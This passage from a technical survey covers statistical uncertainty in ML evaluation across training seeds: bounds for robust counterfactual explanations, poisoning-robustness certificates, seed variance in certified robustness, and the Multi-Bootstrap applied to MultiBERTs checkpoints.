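| Uniform prior | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.91 |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

With ten models and no failures, changing the prior moves the bound by seven points. With 50 models, it moves the bound by about two points. A single failure among ten models lowers the Jeffreys bound by 16 points, so it matters more than the choice of prior.

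The prior also affects how many models an evaluator needs. To support δ = 0.9 at 95% when no model fails, the evaluator needs 18 models under the Jeffreys prior, 28 under the uniform prior and 29 for Clopper-Pearson. The Jeffreys prior saves ten or eleven training runs through its assumptions about q rather than through extra evidence. If the true q is 0.90 and the evaluator trains 20 models, all 20 keep the class with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. The Jeffreys bound is then 0.91, so it is too high in about 12% of such batches. The Bayesian 95% holds on average over values of q drawn from the prior, whereas the Clopper-Pearson guarantee holds for each value of q. Where a failure is serious and the runs are few, the Clopper-Pearson or uniform bound seems safer to publish.

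The paper's lookup table for choosing k doesn't match its algorithm. The table's stated prior is the Jeffreys prior, but its entries fit a uniform prior with the error split between two tails. For k = 20 and α = 0.95, the highest possible bound is 0.839 in the table but 0.91 under the algorithm as written. The table is more conservative, so a user who relies on it will train more models than the algorithm requires.

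### How often the promise held

BetaRCE also repairs explanations that fail the check. It takes an explanation from any existing method and searches for the nearest input that M puts in the desired class and that passes the check. It draws random candidates from a sphere around the starting point and halves the radius until none of them passes. It then searches outwards through successive shells until one passes.

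Stępka and colleagues tested this on six tabular datasets, from 569 breast-cancer records to 6,497 wines. One of the six, HELOC, concerns home-equity loans. The main experiments used neural networks with three layers of 128 units, and further experiments used boosted trees and logistic regression. There were three types of model change:

- new random seeds, with the data and architecture unchanged;
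- bootstrapping, which draws a new training set of the same size from the old one with replacement;
- a new architecture, with three to five layers of 64 to 256 units.

For each configuration, they generated explanations for 90 inputs and checked each one on 30 newly trained models, for a total of 2,700 checks. Their "empirical robustness" is the share of checks in which the class stayed the same.

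On HELOC, explanations from GrowingSpheres, a standard method, held for only 75.2% of the models trained with new seeds. BetaRCE with δ = 0.9 raised this to 90.2%. Another method, RobX, reached 95.5% in its more robust setting, but moved the explanations almost twice as far from their starting points. For an applicant, a longer move can mean paying off more debt than necessary.

The share sometimes fell below δ, the level the method is meant to guarantee. At δ = 0.9, it was 88.0% on HELOC with bootstrapped data, and 85.0% on both the car and rice datasets with new architectures. In a separate comparison averaged over datasets, three of the six results fell below 90%, even though the models used for checking and those used in the search had undergone the same type of change. The lowest was 84.7%, for bootstrapping. Stępka and colleagues call the HELOC shortfall negligible and attribute it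 to the confidence level, which allows some bounds to be wrong.

That reason doesn't seem sufficient. The experiments used 32 retrained models and a 95% lower bound. With those settings, a single failure brings the bound below 0.9, so an accepted explanation must have passed on all 32 models. Under the Jeffreys prior, the posterior mean of q after 32 successes is 32.5/33, or about 98.5%. If the statistical model were right, the average over many accepted explanations should be close to that figure, even counting the few whose bounds are wrong. On HELOC and Diabetes, the averages ranged from 88.0% to 97.5%.

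### Searching with the same 32 models

The search is the more likely cause. BetaRCE tries many candidates on the same retrained models and keeps the nearest one that passes, which favours candidates that pass by chance on those particular models. A candidate with a true q of 0.90 has only a 3.4% chance of passing on all 32 models. If 20 such candidates had independent results, the chance that at least one passed would be about 50%. The chance is lower for 20 neighbouring candidates because they tend to fail on the same models, but the search may try far more than 20.

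The Jeffreys prior is wrong for these candidates because the search begins close to the decision boundary, where small differences between models change the predicted class. A typical candidate there has a lower q than the prior suggests.

There are two ways to repair this, neither of them part of BetaRCE. The first, which usually takes less computation, is to test the final explanation on a fresh set of retrained models and calculate the bound from those results alone. If the explanation fails, the evaluator needs another fresh set for the next attempt. The second is to divide the permitted error among the candidates. For a list of 1,000 candidates fixed in advance, each would have to meet a 0.005% error level instead of 5%, and the Clopper-Pearson bound would require 94 models without a failure instead of 29.

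Reusing the models for many applicants causes a different problem, because the errors in the applicants' bounds then occur together. Stępka and colleagues recommend reuse because the bank can train the models once and store them. If the explanations were chosen without reference to those models, each applicant's bound is as valid as if it were the only one. But an unrepresentative batch of 32 models can make the bounds too high for hundreds of applicants at once, so a 95% level for each bound does not mean that about 95% of the bounds from any one batch are right.

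### Which models count as possible successors

The Beta calculation also assumes that the retrained models are independent draws from the distribution of interest. Separate seeds normally ensure this when each run starts from scratch, but the assumption fails if the runs share a random component that could vary in future. Suppose a developer fine-tunes 50 models from one pretrained network, so the sample contains only one draw of pretraining. Suppose also that the explanation fails for every model fine-tuned from 20% of such networks and holds for every model fine-tuned from the rest. The developer then has an 80% chance of seeing 50 successes and reporting a bound of 0.96, although the true q for a future model with a new pretrained network is 0.80.

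The bound also doesn't cover changes that the user left out. Stępka and colleagues tested this by searching for explanations under one type of change and checking them under another. Explanations made robust to new seeds usually carried over well to new architectures, with averages of about 93%. They did worse on bootstrapped data, where the average fell to 80.5% when DiCE, another standard method, supplied the starting points. Changing the seed doesn't measure how sensitive a decision is to the particular customers in the training set.

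Even bootstrapping only simulates a new sample from the same population. If a recession changes who applies for loans, the next training set will come from a different population. *Probabilistic Framework for Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations Under Data Shifts* models this case with a Wasserstein ball, the set of data distributions within a given distance of the original, and estimates robustness by random sampling. The resulting probability depends on that distance, which the user must choose.

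Other methods change the model directly instead of retraining it. In *Rigorous probabilistic guarantees for robust counterfactual explanations*, Marzari, Leofante and colleagues prove that exactly calculating robustness to plausible shifts in a network's weights is NP-complete. This practically rules out an exact method for large networks, so they offer a probabilistic guarantee instead. Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023) derive another guarantee for neural networks in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*. These approaches avoid retraining, but Stępka and colleagues object that the assumed shifts may be hard to guarantee in practice. That gives somebody who expects to retrain a good reason to prefer actual retrained models.

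### Random training on poisoned data

All the retraining so far used data that no attacker had altered. Taheri and Zamani (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness Certificates against Adversarial Attacks*, also attach a probability to the outcome of random training, but they assume an attacker has poisoned the training set by altering some inputs, each by no more than a given radius. They look for the largest radius at which the trained model's accuracy stays above a chosen threshold with probability at least ρ.

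They treat training as a sequence of random steps. If w_t is the vector of weights after step t, D_Δ the poisoned data and ξ_t the randomness in that step, then

w_{t+1} = f(w_t, D_Δ, ξ_t).

Final weights are unsafe if they give too low an accuracy. To bound the probability of reaching them, Taheri and Zamani use a barrier certificate, a function B(w, t) that meets three conditions:

- B is at most 1 − ρ for all permitted starting weights.
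- B is at least 1 for all unsafe weights at the final step T.
- The expected value of B never rises from one step to the next, for any poisoning within the radius.

If B is also never negative, the guarantee follows from Markov's inequality. Under that inequality, a non-negative quantity with mean μ reaches 1 with probability at most μ. For ρ = 0.95, B starts at 0.05 or less and its expected value can't rise, so training ends in unsafe weights with probability at most 5%.

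Nobody can write down such a function for a real network, so a second neural network has to learn it from examples. An earlier version of the work, Taheri, Sabanayagam and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness Certificates for Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, describes the procedure in detail, though without the random term ξ_t. The researchers train models on data poisoned to different degrees, label the final weights as safe or unsafe, and fit the barrier to these examples. They then check the fitted barrier on N new samples of poisoned training. To conclude with confidence 1 − β that the conditions fail with probability at most ε, they require

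N ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε).

For ε = 0.1 and β = 0.05, this gives 29, the same number as the Clopper-Pearson bound for an explanation that never fails, because both come from (1 − ε)ᴺ ≤ β. But this method avoids the selection problem in BetaRCE's search because it doesn't use the new samples to fit the barrier.

The 2026 certificate therefore involves two probabilities, as (δ, α)-robustness does. The value ρ refers to the randomness of training, and the confidence level refers to the finite sample used to check the barrier. The confidence level is not a posterior probability, because the method uses no prior.

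In the 2025 version, ε is the probability of a violation when the poisoned data come from the researchers' sampling process. A real attacker would instead look for poisoned data in the fraction ε where the conditions fail. The sampled check alone therefore doesn't establish the worst-case claim, which covers all poisoning within the radius. Taheri and Zamani check their barrier with the same kind of sampled problem, so this concern probably applies to the 2026 certificate too.

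## Ten seeds of a certified network: three intervals from one experiment

Le and Cao's experiment gives a count out of 100 for each of ten networks, which shows how robust each one was in more detail than a yes-or-no result would. The same counts are enough to work out a checkpoint interval, a mean interval and a next-run interval.

### The experiment

The networks were ResNet4 models, small versions of a common design for recognising images. Le and Cao trained the ten for each dataset with an ordinary loss function rather than one designed to make networks robust. They stopped the Mars runs at 84% test accuracy and the MNIST runs at 99.4%.

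According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), α,β-CROWN encloses a network's outputs between linear functions of the input and adjusts those functions to make the enclosure as tight as it can. A typical unit in these networks outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. α,β-CROWN can split the problem into these two cases and get tighter bounds in each. Each case may need splitting again, and the five minutes allowed for each input may run out before the splitting is finished.

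The certified share varied between seeds on both datasets, but far more on MNIST than on Mars. On MNIST, the average share was 81.6% at a radius of 0.006, 54.3% at 0.007 and 22.3% at 0.008, with standard deviations across seeds of 22.3, 28.9 and 20.5 points. On Mars, the average fell from 77.3% at a radius of 0.0003 to 39.1% at 0.0009. The standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at the first five radii and 11.8 at the largest.

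### A model with two levels

Some of this variation would appear even if all ten networks were equally robust, because 100 inputs are a small sample. A hierarchical model separates that part from the real differences. In this section, r(m) is the share of all possible inputs that the verifier would certify for network m within five minutes. If network j has certified share r_j and passes on k_j of N = 100 inputs, the model is

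k_j | r_j ~ Binomial(N, r_j),

r_j ~ Beta(a, b).

The first line describes randomness in the inputs, and the second describes randomness in training. The Beta distribution is therefore the run distribution, with mean μ = a/(a + b) and variance τ² = μ(1 − μ)/(a + b + 1). The networks are nearly alike when a + b is large and differ widely when it is small.

In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) use a similar model for a different measurement. They trained six kinds of model on 50 random subsets of the training data and counted how many test points fell within each model's 90% prediction intervals. Their counts follow a Beta-Binomial distribution, which is what the two lines above give once r_j is averaged out. They also use partial pooling, so each method's estimate uses some information from the others.

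A full Bayesian analysis would put priors on a and b and fit all ten counts, as Zhan and colleagues do with their own data. The published mean and standard deviation are enough for an approximation. (The calculations in this section start from Le and Cao's published figures but are not theirs, except where stated.) Under the model, the law of total variance becomes

Var(k/N) = τ² + (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/N.

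For MNIST at a radius of 0.007, the left side is 0.289², or 0.0835, and μ(1 − μ) is 0.543 × 0.457, or 0.248. Solving for τ² gives 0.0819, so the true shares have a standard deviation of about 28.6 points. Sampling only 100 inputs accounts for almost none of the observed 28.9 points. If all ten networks had been equally robust, their scores would have had a standard deviation of only about 5 points.

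The formula for the variance of a Beta distribution then gives a + b ≈ 2.03, so a ≈ 1.1 and b ≈ 0.9. A Beta(1, 1) distribution is uniform, so the fitted run distribution is almost flat between 0 and 100%. Ten draws from a uniform distribution span 82 points on average, and the largest gap between seeds that Le and Cao found was 83 points.

### The three intervals

Suppose the checkpoint in hand certifies 54 of the 100 inputs. With a flat prior, its certified share has a Beta(55, 47) posterior and a 95% checkpoint interval of 44 to 64%. The fitted prior, Beta(1.1, 0.9), gives nearly the same interval.

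The interval for the mean uses the t formula for ten runs. The standard error is 28.9/√10, or 9.1 points, and the multiplier is 2.26, so the interval is 54.3 ± 20.7, or 34 to 75%.

For the next run, the normal formula gives an impossible range of −14% to 123%, while the central 95% of the fitted Beta distribution runs from about 4% to 98%. Under the fitted distribution, the next network has about a 24% chance of certifying more than 80% of inputs and a 16% chance of certifying less than 20%.

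The table compares these results with those of the Mars networks at a radius of 0.0006, where the mean was 62.1% and the standard deviation was 5.9 points.

| 95% interval | MNIST, radius 0.007 | Mars, radius 0.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint (54 or 62 of 100 certified, flat prior) | 44 to 64% | 52 to 71% |
| Mean | 34 to 75% | 58 to 66% |
| Next run | 4 to 98% | 55 to 69% |

On MNIST, knowing that a network came from this training procedure gives almost no information about its certified share, so it makes sense to verify each network individually. On Mars, the next-run interval is narrower than the checkpoint interval, even though it describes a network that nobody has tested. This happens because the checkpoint interval's flat prior doesn't use the results from the other nine networks. With the fitted run distribution as the prior, the checkpoint interval shrinks to 57 to 67%.

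The next-run intervals treat a and b as known, but ten networks are too few to estimate them well. For the MNIST scores, the usual 95% interval for a standard deviation runs from 20 to 53 points, although a quantity confined to 0–100% can't have a standard deviation above 50. At the lower end, the run distribution would have a single peak, and the next-run interval would be roughly 16 to 90%. At the upper end, nearly all networks would be close to 0 or 100%. The data don't distinguish between these shapes, but the next-run interval is very wide either way.

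### Comparing two training procedures

The mean interval is the relevant one for comparing training procedures, such as the pruning ratios in Le and Cao's *Verifying Local Robustness of Pruned Safety-Critical Networks* (2026). Pruning sets a network's smallest weights to zero, which reduces the computation needed to run it and may make it easier to verify. Le and Cao pruned the networks by 10 to 80%, retrained them to the same accuracy and verified them again. They concluded that the best pruning ratio is 40–50% for MNIST and 70–80% for Mars.

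The intervals support only part of this. At a radius of 0.007 on MNIST, pruning 40% of the weights raised the average certified share from 54.3% to 59.7%. If we treat the two groups of ten networks as independent, the standard error of that difference is 12.5 points, so the 5.4-point gain could easily be luck. Comparing each pruned network with the unpruned one it started from might reduce this error. Pruning 80% lowered the average to 16.6%, and this fall of 37.7 points, with a standard error of about 10, is convincing despite the variation between seeds.

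Le and Cao's paper on seeds makes a similar criticism of other work. They surveyed 11 papers on improving certified robustness and recorded the largest gain each claimed in any experiment. The two highest were 9.85 and 8.5 points, and none of the papers reported an uncertainty estimate or a confidence interval. Le and Cao tested whether the standard deviation across seeds was larger than these gains, using a chi-square test. For MNIST the evidence was very strong, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³ against the larger gain. For Mars, the p-values were 0.171 against 9.85 points and 0.0456 against 8.5. They conclude that most marginal gains in the field are probably no larger than the standard deviation between seeds and are therefore unconvincing.

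The Mars result is weaker than it appears. The test uses the standard deviation at the largest radius, 11.8 points. At the other five radii, the standard deviation was smaller than both gains. Choosing the most variable of six radii makes a p-value just under 0.05 hard to interpret.

A more serious problem is that the 11 papers concern methods for making networks more certifiable, whereas Le and Cao's networks had ordinary training. Such methods often use certified training, which includes a verifier's bounds, or an approximation to them, in the loss function. Networks trained this way seem to vary much less. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) compared certified training methods under equal conditions and found standard deviations of around 0.1 point across three seeds on MNIST. *On the Paradox of Certified Training* (2021) reports ten-seed results for interval bound propagation training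 on MNIST, with average certified shares of 70.7% and 86.1% in two settings and standard deviations of 2.45 and 0.56 points. An effect of 28.9 points in ordinary networks therefore doesn't show that a gain of a few points from certified training is noise.

There are still reasons to distrust small gains. Mao and colleagues found that much of the claimed advantage of newer methods disappeared once they tuned the older ones equally well. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, MTL-IBP led plain interval bound propagation by 0.52 points in published figures (93.62% against 93.10%) but by 0.10 points after retuning (93.90% against 93.80%). The retuned gap is about as large as the variation between seeds, so a single run of each method couldn't show which was better.

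### Adjusting one network's score

The hierarchical model also gives an estimate for each individual network. If network j certifies k of N inputs, its posterior is Beta(a + k, b + N − k), by the same rule as for the retrained models in the loan example. The mean of that posterior is (a + k)/(a + b + N). Since a = μ(a + b), we can rewrite it as

E[r_j | k] = w·(k/N) + (1 − w)·μ, where w = N/(N + a + b).

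The estimate is a weighted average of the network's own score and the average for the training procedure. Statisticians call this shrinkage because it pulls extreme scores towards the average. The weight on the network's own score, w, is also the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from real differences between networks, τ²/Var(k/N). If w is close to 1, the score needs little adjustment.

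For MNIST at a radius of 0.007, w is 0.98. A network that certifies 95 of 100 inputs has an estimated share of 94.2%, so shrinkage barely changes the estimate. For Mars at a radius of 0.0006, a + b is about 206 and w is only 0.33. A network that certifies 72 inputs, ten more than average, has an estimated share of about 65%.

The split-half correlations can serve to check these weights, because Le and Cao measured them separately from the standard deviations. If sampling noise is binomial, the noise term in the earlier formula for the expected correlation is (μ(1 − μ) − τ²)/50. The table compares the correlations that the formula then predicts from the published means and standard deviations with those that Le and Cao found.

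| Dataset | Radius | Mean certified | Standard deviation | Predicted correlation | Measured correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 | 96% | 98.9% |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 | 96% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 | 94% | 96.6% |
| Mars | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 | 35% | 83.4% |
| Mars | 0.0005 | 67.5% | 4.9 | 5% | 41.6% |
| Mars | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 | 20% | 31.1% |
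| Mars | 0.0007 | 55.8% | 6.3 | 24% | 45.5% |
| Mars | 0.0008 | 48.4% | 6.0 | 18% | 57.6% |
| Mars | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 | 72% | 73.3% |

The model gets the main pattern right. It predicts high correlations for MNIST and lower ones for Mars, except at the largest Mars radius, where the networks really differ. But the measured correlation is higher than the prediction in all nine rows, which suggests the model overstates the noise.

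The likely reason is that all ten networks were tested on the same inputs, while the binomial formula assumes a fresh sample for each. If every network passed on the same 62 images and failed on the other 38, each would score 62, but the formula would still give a standard deviation of about 5 points.

We can avoid this assumption by computing the weight from the correlation. If the correlation between halves is ρ, the standard formula for the full set is w = 2ρ/(1 + ρ). With ρ = 0.311, this gives w = 0.47 instead of 0.33, and the estimate for the network that certified 72 inputs rises from 65% to about 67%. Neither weight is precise, because with ten networks a 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.31 runs from about −0.40 to 0.79.

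### The best of ten seeds

Shrinkage explains why the best seed's score usually overstates its robustness. The network with the highest score of the ten tends to be good but also lucky with the test inputs, so its score usually falls on new inputs even though the network is just as good.

The highest of ten draws from a normal distribution lies 1.54 standard deviations above the mean on average. At a radius of 0.0006, the best of ten Mars networks would therefore score about 71% on average. With w = 0.47, only about four of its nine points above the average should carry over to new inputs, giving an expected certified share of 66%. Publishing 71% would overstate its robustness by about five points. On MNIST at a radius of 0.007, choosing the best seed yields a network far more certifiable than average, and its score would overstate its robustness by less than one point.

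The shrinkage estimate needs no further correction for selecting the best network, provided that the prior matches the run distribution. Each network's posterior depends only on its own count and the prior, and selecting the best of the ten changes neither. The prior did not match in the search for loan explanations, where candidates near the decision boundary were worse than the Jeffreys prior implied. In Le and Cao's experiment, the prior is estimated from the networks themselves, so it should be roughly right, though ten networks are a small sample.

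*On the Paradox of Certified Training* reported the best results of the ten seeds. With the standard deviations above, those results would be about 3.8 and 0.9 points higher than the averages. Choosing other training settings by their test scores also inflates results. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) compared tuning on the test set with tuning on separate validation data for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Tuning on the test set almost always gave better trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and certified accuracy, and the paper concludes that earlier published results were "substantially inflated".

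### Why accuracy varies so little

Jordan (2024), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, reaches a conclusion about accuracy that seems opposite to the MNIST result. Jordan trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths. After the longest training, average accuracy was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. Jordan then split the 10,000 test images into halves. The network that scored best on the first half did no better than average on the second, and the top quarter on the first half were only 0.02 points above average on the second. Retraining until a network scores well would therefore be useless here.

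To measure how much of the variation is real, Jordan derived a formula that doesn't assume binomial noise. If p_i is the share of training runs that get test example i wrong, the estimate of the true variance is

N/(N − 1) × [ variance of the test score across runs − (1/N²) Σ p_i(1 − p_i) ].

The sum is the variance the test score would have if a network's errors on different images were independent. An image that every network gets right or every network gets wrong adds nothing to it, which solves the problem of shared inputs. For the longest training, the standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.149 points, but the formula gives a standard deviation of only 0.033 points for true accuracy. The binomial formula would give 0.23 points from sampling alone, which is more than the total observed variation.

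This does not contradict Le and Cao, whose networks also had nearly equal accuracy, partly because of their stopping rule. We need to explain why equally accurate networks differ so much in how many inputs the verifier can certify.

One of Jordan's proofs gives part of the answer. The variance in true error across runs equals the average covariance between errors on two randomly chosen examples, so networks differ in true error only to the extent that results on different inputs rise and fall together. In Jordan's long training runs, they almost never do. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one photograph correctly, 60.7% classified another correctly, and 21.83% classified both correctly, close to the 21.97% expected if the two results were unrelated.

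In certification at a fixed radius, by contrast, a single property of the network can affect every input at once. If a network's outputs react a little less to changes in the input, every image may become certifiable out to a slightly larger radius. On MNIST, the average certified share falls by about 30 points for each increase of 0.001 in the radius. A network whose certifiable radii were all larger by 0.001, or about 14%, would therefore gain roughly 30 points at a radius of 0.007. The standard deviation of 28.9 points could come from a difference of this size or less, since averaging over seeds makes the curve flatter than that of any one network. If this explanation is right, the seeds would look much more alike when compared by the radius at which each network certifies half of the inputs.

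The length of training may also matter. After only four epochs (passes through the training data), the true accuracies in Jordan's experiment had a standard deviation of 0.52 points, about 16 times the standard deviation after 64 epochs. Le and Cao stopped each run as soon as it reached an accuracy threshold, so some networks may have trained for longer than others, and some may have stopped before they had stabilized. Training all ten networks for the same long period would show whether the stopping rule contributes to the variation in certified robustness.

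Jordan also found two exceptions in which seeds made a real difference. One was fine-tuning BERT-Large, an early language model, to recognise sentences with the same meaning. Across 1,000 runs, the standard deviation of its test accuracy was 2.24 points, and nearly all of that was real (2.08). For the smaller BERT-Base, the figures were 0.80 and 0.21. The other was testing on images of a different kind from the training images, where the variance was at least six times as large as on the usual test set. How much weight to give one model's score therefore depends on the model and the test, and the result for ordinary accuracy doesn't carry over to robustness.

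### Shared inputs and verifier timeouts

The mean intervals above also omit an error shared by all the networks, which comes from testing them on the same 100 inputs. In the worst case, this error has a standard deviation of about 4 points on MNIST and widens the mean interval from 34–75% to 32–77%. On Mars, it is almost 5 points and could widen the interval from 58–66% to roughly 52–72%. Testing more images would be more useful for Mars, while training more networks would be more useful for MNIST. Le and Cao also used the first 100 inputs rather than a random sample, so even the wider intervals depend on those inputs being typical.

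A harder limitation is that the certified share does not distinguish timeouts from counterexamples. Suppose one network, tested on 100 inputs, has 54 proofs, 16 counterexamples and 30 timeouts. The network is robust on between 54 and 84 of the inputs, and no calculation based on the 54 alone can narrow that range.

The gap can be very large for networks not trained for certification. Mao and colleagues trained an MNIST network on adversarial examples and attacked it at a radius of 0.1. It withstood the attack on 98.97% of the test images, but their verifier could not certify any of the first ten within 1,000 seconds each. Le and Cao's radii were at least 12 times smaller, which makes proofs much easier, but their time limit was also shorter.

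The number of timeouts may well depend on the seed. A verifier that splits cases needs more time when many units could be either on or off within the perturbation ball, and the number of such units depends on the trained weights. Two equally robust networks could therefore have very different certified shares, because the verifier finishes in four minutes on one and would need six on the other. Part of the 28.9 points would then measure how easily the networks can be verified. Le and Cao suggest that a similar effect explains why pruning helped, arguing that fewer connections simplify the verifier's search.

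Reporting proofs, counterexamples and timeouts separately for each seed would show how much this matters. The verification competition described by Kaulen and colleagues already makes the distinction in its scoring, which gives tools ten points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and none for a timeout. If the number of counterexamples varied between seeds as much as the number of proofs, the differences in robustness would be real. If most of the variation were in the timeouts, running the verifier for longer on a few of the worst networks would test whether the differences are real with little extra compute. Even then, the results would apply only to one small architecture with one set of training settings, since the ten networks on each dataset differ only in the seed.

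## Language models: from a single checkpoint to 25 pretraining runs

Le and Cao could train ten times on each dataset because their networks were small. Language models cost far more to train, so most researchers study a checkpoint that someone else trained and released. Language models are also trained in stages. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text from a very large collection, and fine-tuning then adapts it to a task or teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Each stage has its own random seed, and someone who fine-tunes a released checkpoint can vary only the fine-tuning seed.

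In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem for BERT, a Google language model that thousands of papers had studied, mostly through a few released checkpoints. They distinguished a checkpoint (the "artifact") from the "procedure" that created it. To let others study the procedure, they pretrained BERT 25 times with different initial weights and data order and released all the checkpoints. Each run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's TPU chips.

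### Resampling seeds and test examples

Sellam and colleagues also proposed a statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap, for estimating how uncertain the average score over seeds is. A bootstrap treats the sample in hand as if it were the whole population and draws new samples from it. The Multi-Bootstrap starts with a table that has one row per test example and one column per pretraining seed. Each cell holds one model's score on one example. The steps are:

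1. Draw as many columns as the table has, at random and with replacement, so that some seeds appear several times and others not at all.
2. Draw the rows in the same way, separately from the columns.
3. Average the cells where the drawn rows and columns meet.
4. Repeat this many times (Sellam and colleagues used 1,000 repetitions).
5. Take the range that holds the middle 95% of the averages as the 95% confidence interval.

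If each pretraining seed has several fine-tuned models, each repetition averages their scores. Otherwise, five fine-tunings of one checkpoint would count as five independent pretraining runs.

The reason for drawing both rows and columns is clear from the earlier split of a score into μ + a(m) + b(x) + c(m, x). With n seeds and N test examples, the variance of the overall average is

τ²/n + Var(b)/N + Var(c)/(nN).

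Resampling only the columns would miss the second term, the shared-input error that the mean intervals for Le and Cao's networks left out. The third term hardly matters when n and N are both large, and Sellam and colleagues' proof that the method works depends on this.

The proof says little about small numbers of seeds, for which the bootstrap interval is too narrow. If noise from the test examples is negligible, the interval from 25 seeds is about 93% as wide as the usual t interval, but the interval from five seeds is only about 63% as wide. (This comparison is not in the paper.)

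### Fixed baselines, paired seeds and unpaired seeds

Sellam and colleagues describe three kinds of comparison. In the first, the baseline is a single number, such as human performance or an old checkpoint's score. The Multi-Bootstrap gives an interval for the new procedure, and the researcher reports where the baseline falls relative to it. On SQuAD 2.0, a question-answering test, the average of the new BERT models beat the original BERT by 1.9 to 2.9 points. This shows only that the average new run beats the one original checkpoint, which may have been an unlucky draw, although Sellam and colleagues present it as evidence that their procedure is better than the original one.

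The second design is paired. It applies when a researcher can make some change to every checkpoint and compare each one with its own altered version. The Multi-Bootstrap draws the same seeds and the same test examples for both. Pairing helps because

Var(B − A) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B),

and a seed that gives a high score without the change usually gives a high score with it too. The covariance is then positive, and the variation that the two versions share cancels. For five of the seeds, Sellam and colleagues had checkpoints from both one million and two million training steps. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the bootstrapped accuracies for the two lengths overlapped a great deal. But the difference within each draw was nearly always positive, with an average of 0.7 points and a p-value below 0.001.

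*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tests whether a model learns better if it first trains on an artificial language of matching brackets. For a model with 3 billion parameters (weights), three seeds gave baseline scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5, and gains of 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. By the t formula, the paired interval for the gain is about 1.8 ± 0.3 points. Treating the two sets of three runs as unrelated would widen it to about ± 0.5. On a grammar test called BLiMP, the change ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points across the same seeds, so even with pairing, these three seeds don't show whether the bracket training helps.

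When the two procedures don't share checkpoints, the third design draws seeds separately for each but uses the same test examples for both. This treats the errors due to seeds as uncorrelated. The resulting interval is too wide if they are positively correlated, and too narrow only if they are negatively correlated, which Sellam and colleagues consider unlikely.

### Gender bias across 25 checkpoints

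The main case study is coreference, the task of working out which noun a pronoun refers to. A biased model may link "she" to a nurse and "he" to a doctor regardless of what the sentence means. The test sentences cover 60 occupations. The bias score is the correlation between the model's tendency to link each occupation to "she" or "he" and that occupation's gender balance in US employment statistics, so a score of zero means no relationship.

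For each of the 25 checkpoints, Sellam and colleagues trained five coreference models. Accuracy was similar across pretraining seeds, at 62.6 ± 1.2%, but the bias score ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7. They then continued pretraining every checkpoint for 50,000 steps on text in which they had randomly swapped the gender of pronouns. In the paired analysis, average bias fell from 0.423 to 0.261 (p = 0.001), and accuracy hardly changed.

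Results from a single checkpoint could have been misleading. The treated models had bias scores from 0.0 to 0.4, so an untreated model from one seed could easily look less biased than a treated model from another. Sellam and colleagues also compared two untreated checkpoints, training 25 coreference models on each. The bias scores were 0.368 and 0.571 (p = 0.009), and this difference of 0.203, due to the seed alone, was larger than the average effect of the treatment.

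They also pretrained 25 new models from scratch on the altered text, which required the unpaired design. Average bias was 0.192, compared with 0.256 for the models that had only continued training on it, and the p-value was 0.132. Resampling only the seeds would have given 0.005, and resampling only the occupations 0.053, so ignoring either source of error would have made the evidence look stronger than it was. Working backwards from these p-values suggests that the choice of 60 occupations contributed roughly twice as much variance as the choice of seeds. Testing more occupations would probably have helped more than pretraining more models. (This is a rough calculation of the variances, not one from the paper.)

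### A Bayesian model with seed and item effects

The Multi-Bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the mean over seeds, not a credible interval, and it doesn't describe where the next model's score is likely to fall. A Bayesian model can supply both a credible interval for the mean and a next-run interval by extending the two-level model for certified networks to include differences between test items. Let p_ji be the probability that the model from seed j passes item i. A standard choice is

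log(p_ji / (1 − p_ji)) = α + u_j + v_i + w_ji,

u_j ~ N(0, σ_u²), v_i ~ N(0, σ_v²), w_ji ~ N(0, σ_w²).

Modeling the logarithm of the odds keeps every probability between 0 and 1. The random effects u_j and v_i describe how good the seed is and how easy the item is, while w_ji allows a particular model to do unusually well or badly on a particular item. Estimating w_ji requires several answers from each model to each item. If each checkpoint has several fine-tunings, each fine-tuning gets its own effect within its pretraining seed.

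After choosing priors for α and the three standard deviations, we can compute all three intervals from posterior samples. The checkpoint interval keeps the value of u_j for the model being evaluated and averages over items. The mean interval also averages over seeds, and the next-run interval draws a new seed effect. The data largely determine σ_u when there are 25 seeds, but with only three, the prior on σ_u strongly influences both the mean and next-run intervals, so it needs to be reported with them.

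### Equal accuracy and unequal stress tests

Gender bias is one of several properties that ordinary accuracy doesn't measure. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, researchers pretrained a larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each checkpoint 20 times on MNLI. All 100 models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on the standard test. The researchers then tested the models on stress tests that penalise shortcuts. One of these, HANS, includes sentence pairs that share most of their words even though the second doesn't follow from the first.

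Scores varied much more on most of the stress tests than on the standard test, and standard accuracy predicted them poorly. The rank correlation between HANS scores and standard accuracy was only 0.07. Sellam and colleagues found a similar pattern with their own checkpoints, where accuracy on the misleading HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 points across pretraining seeds.

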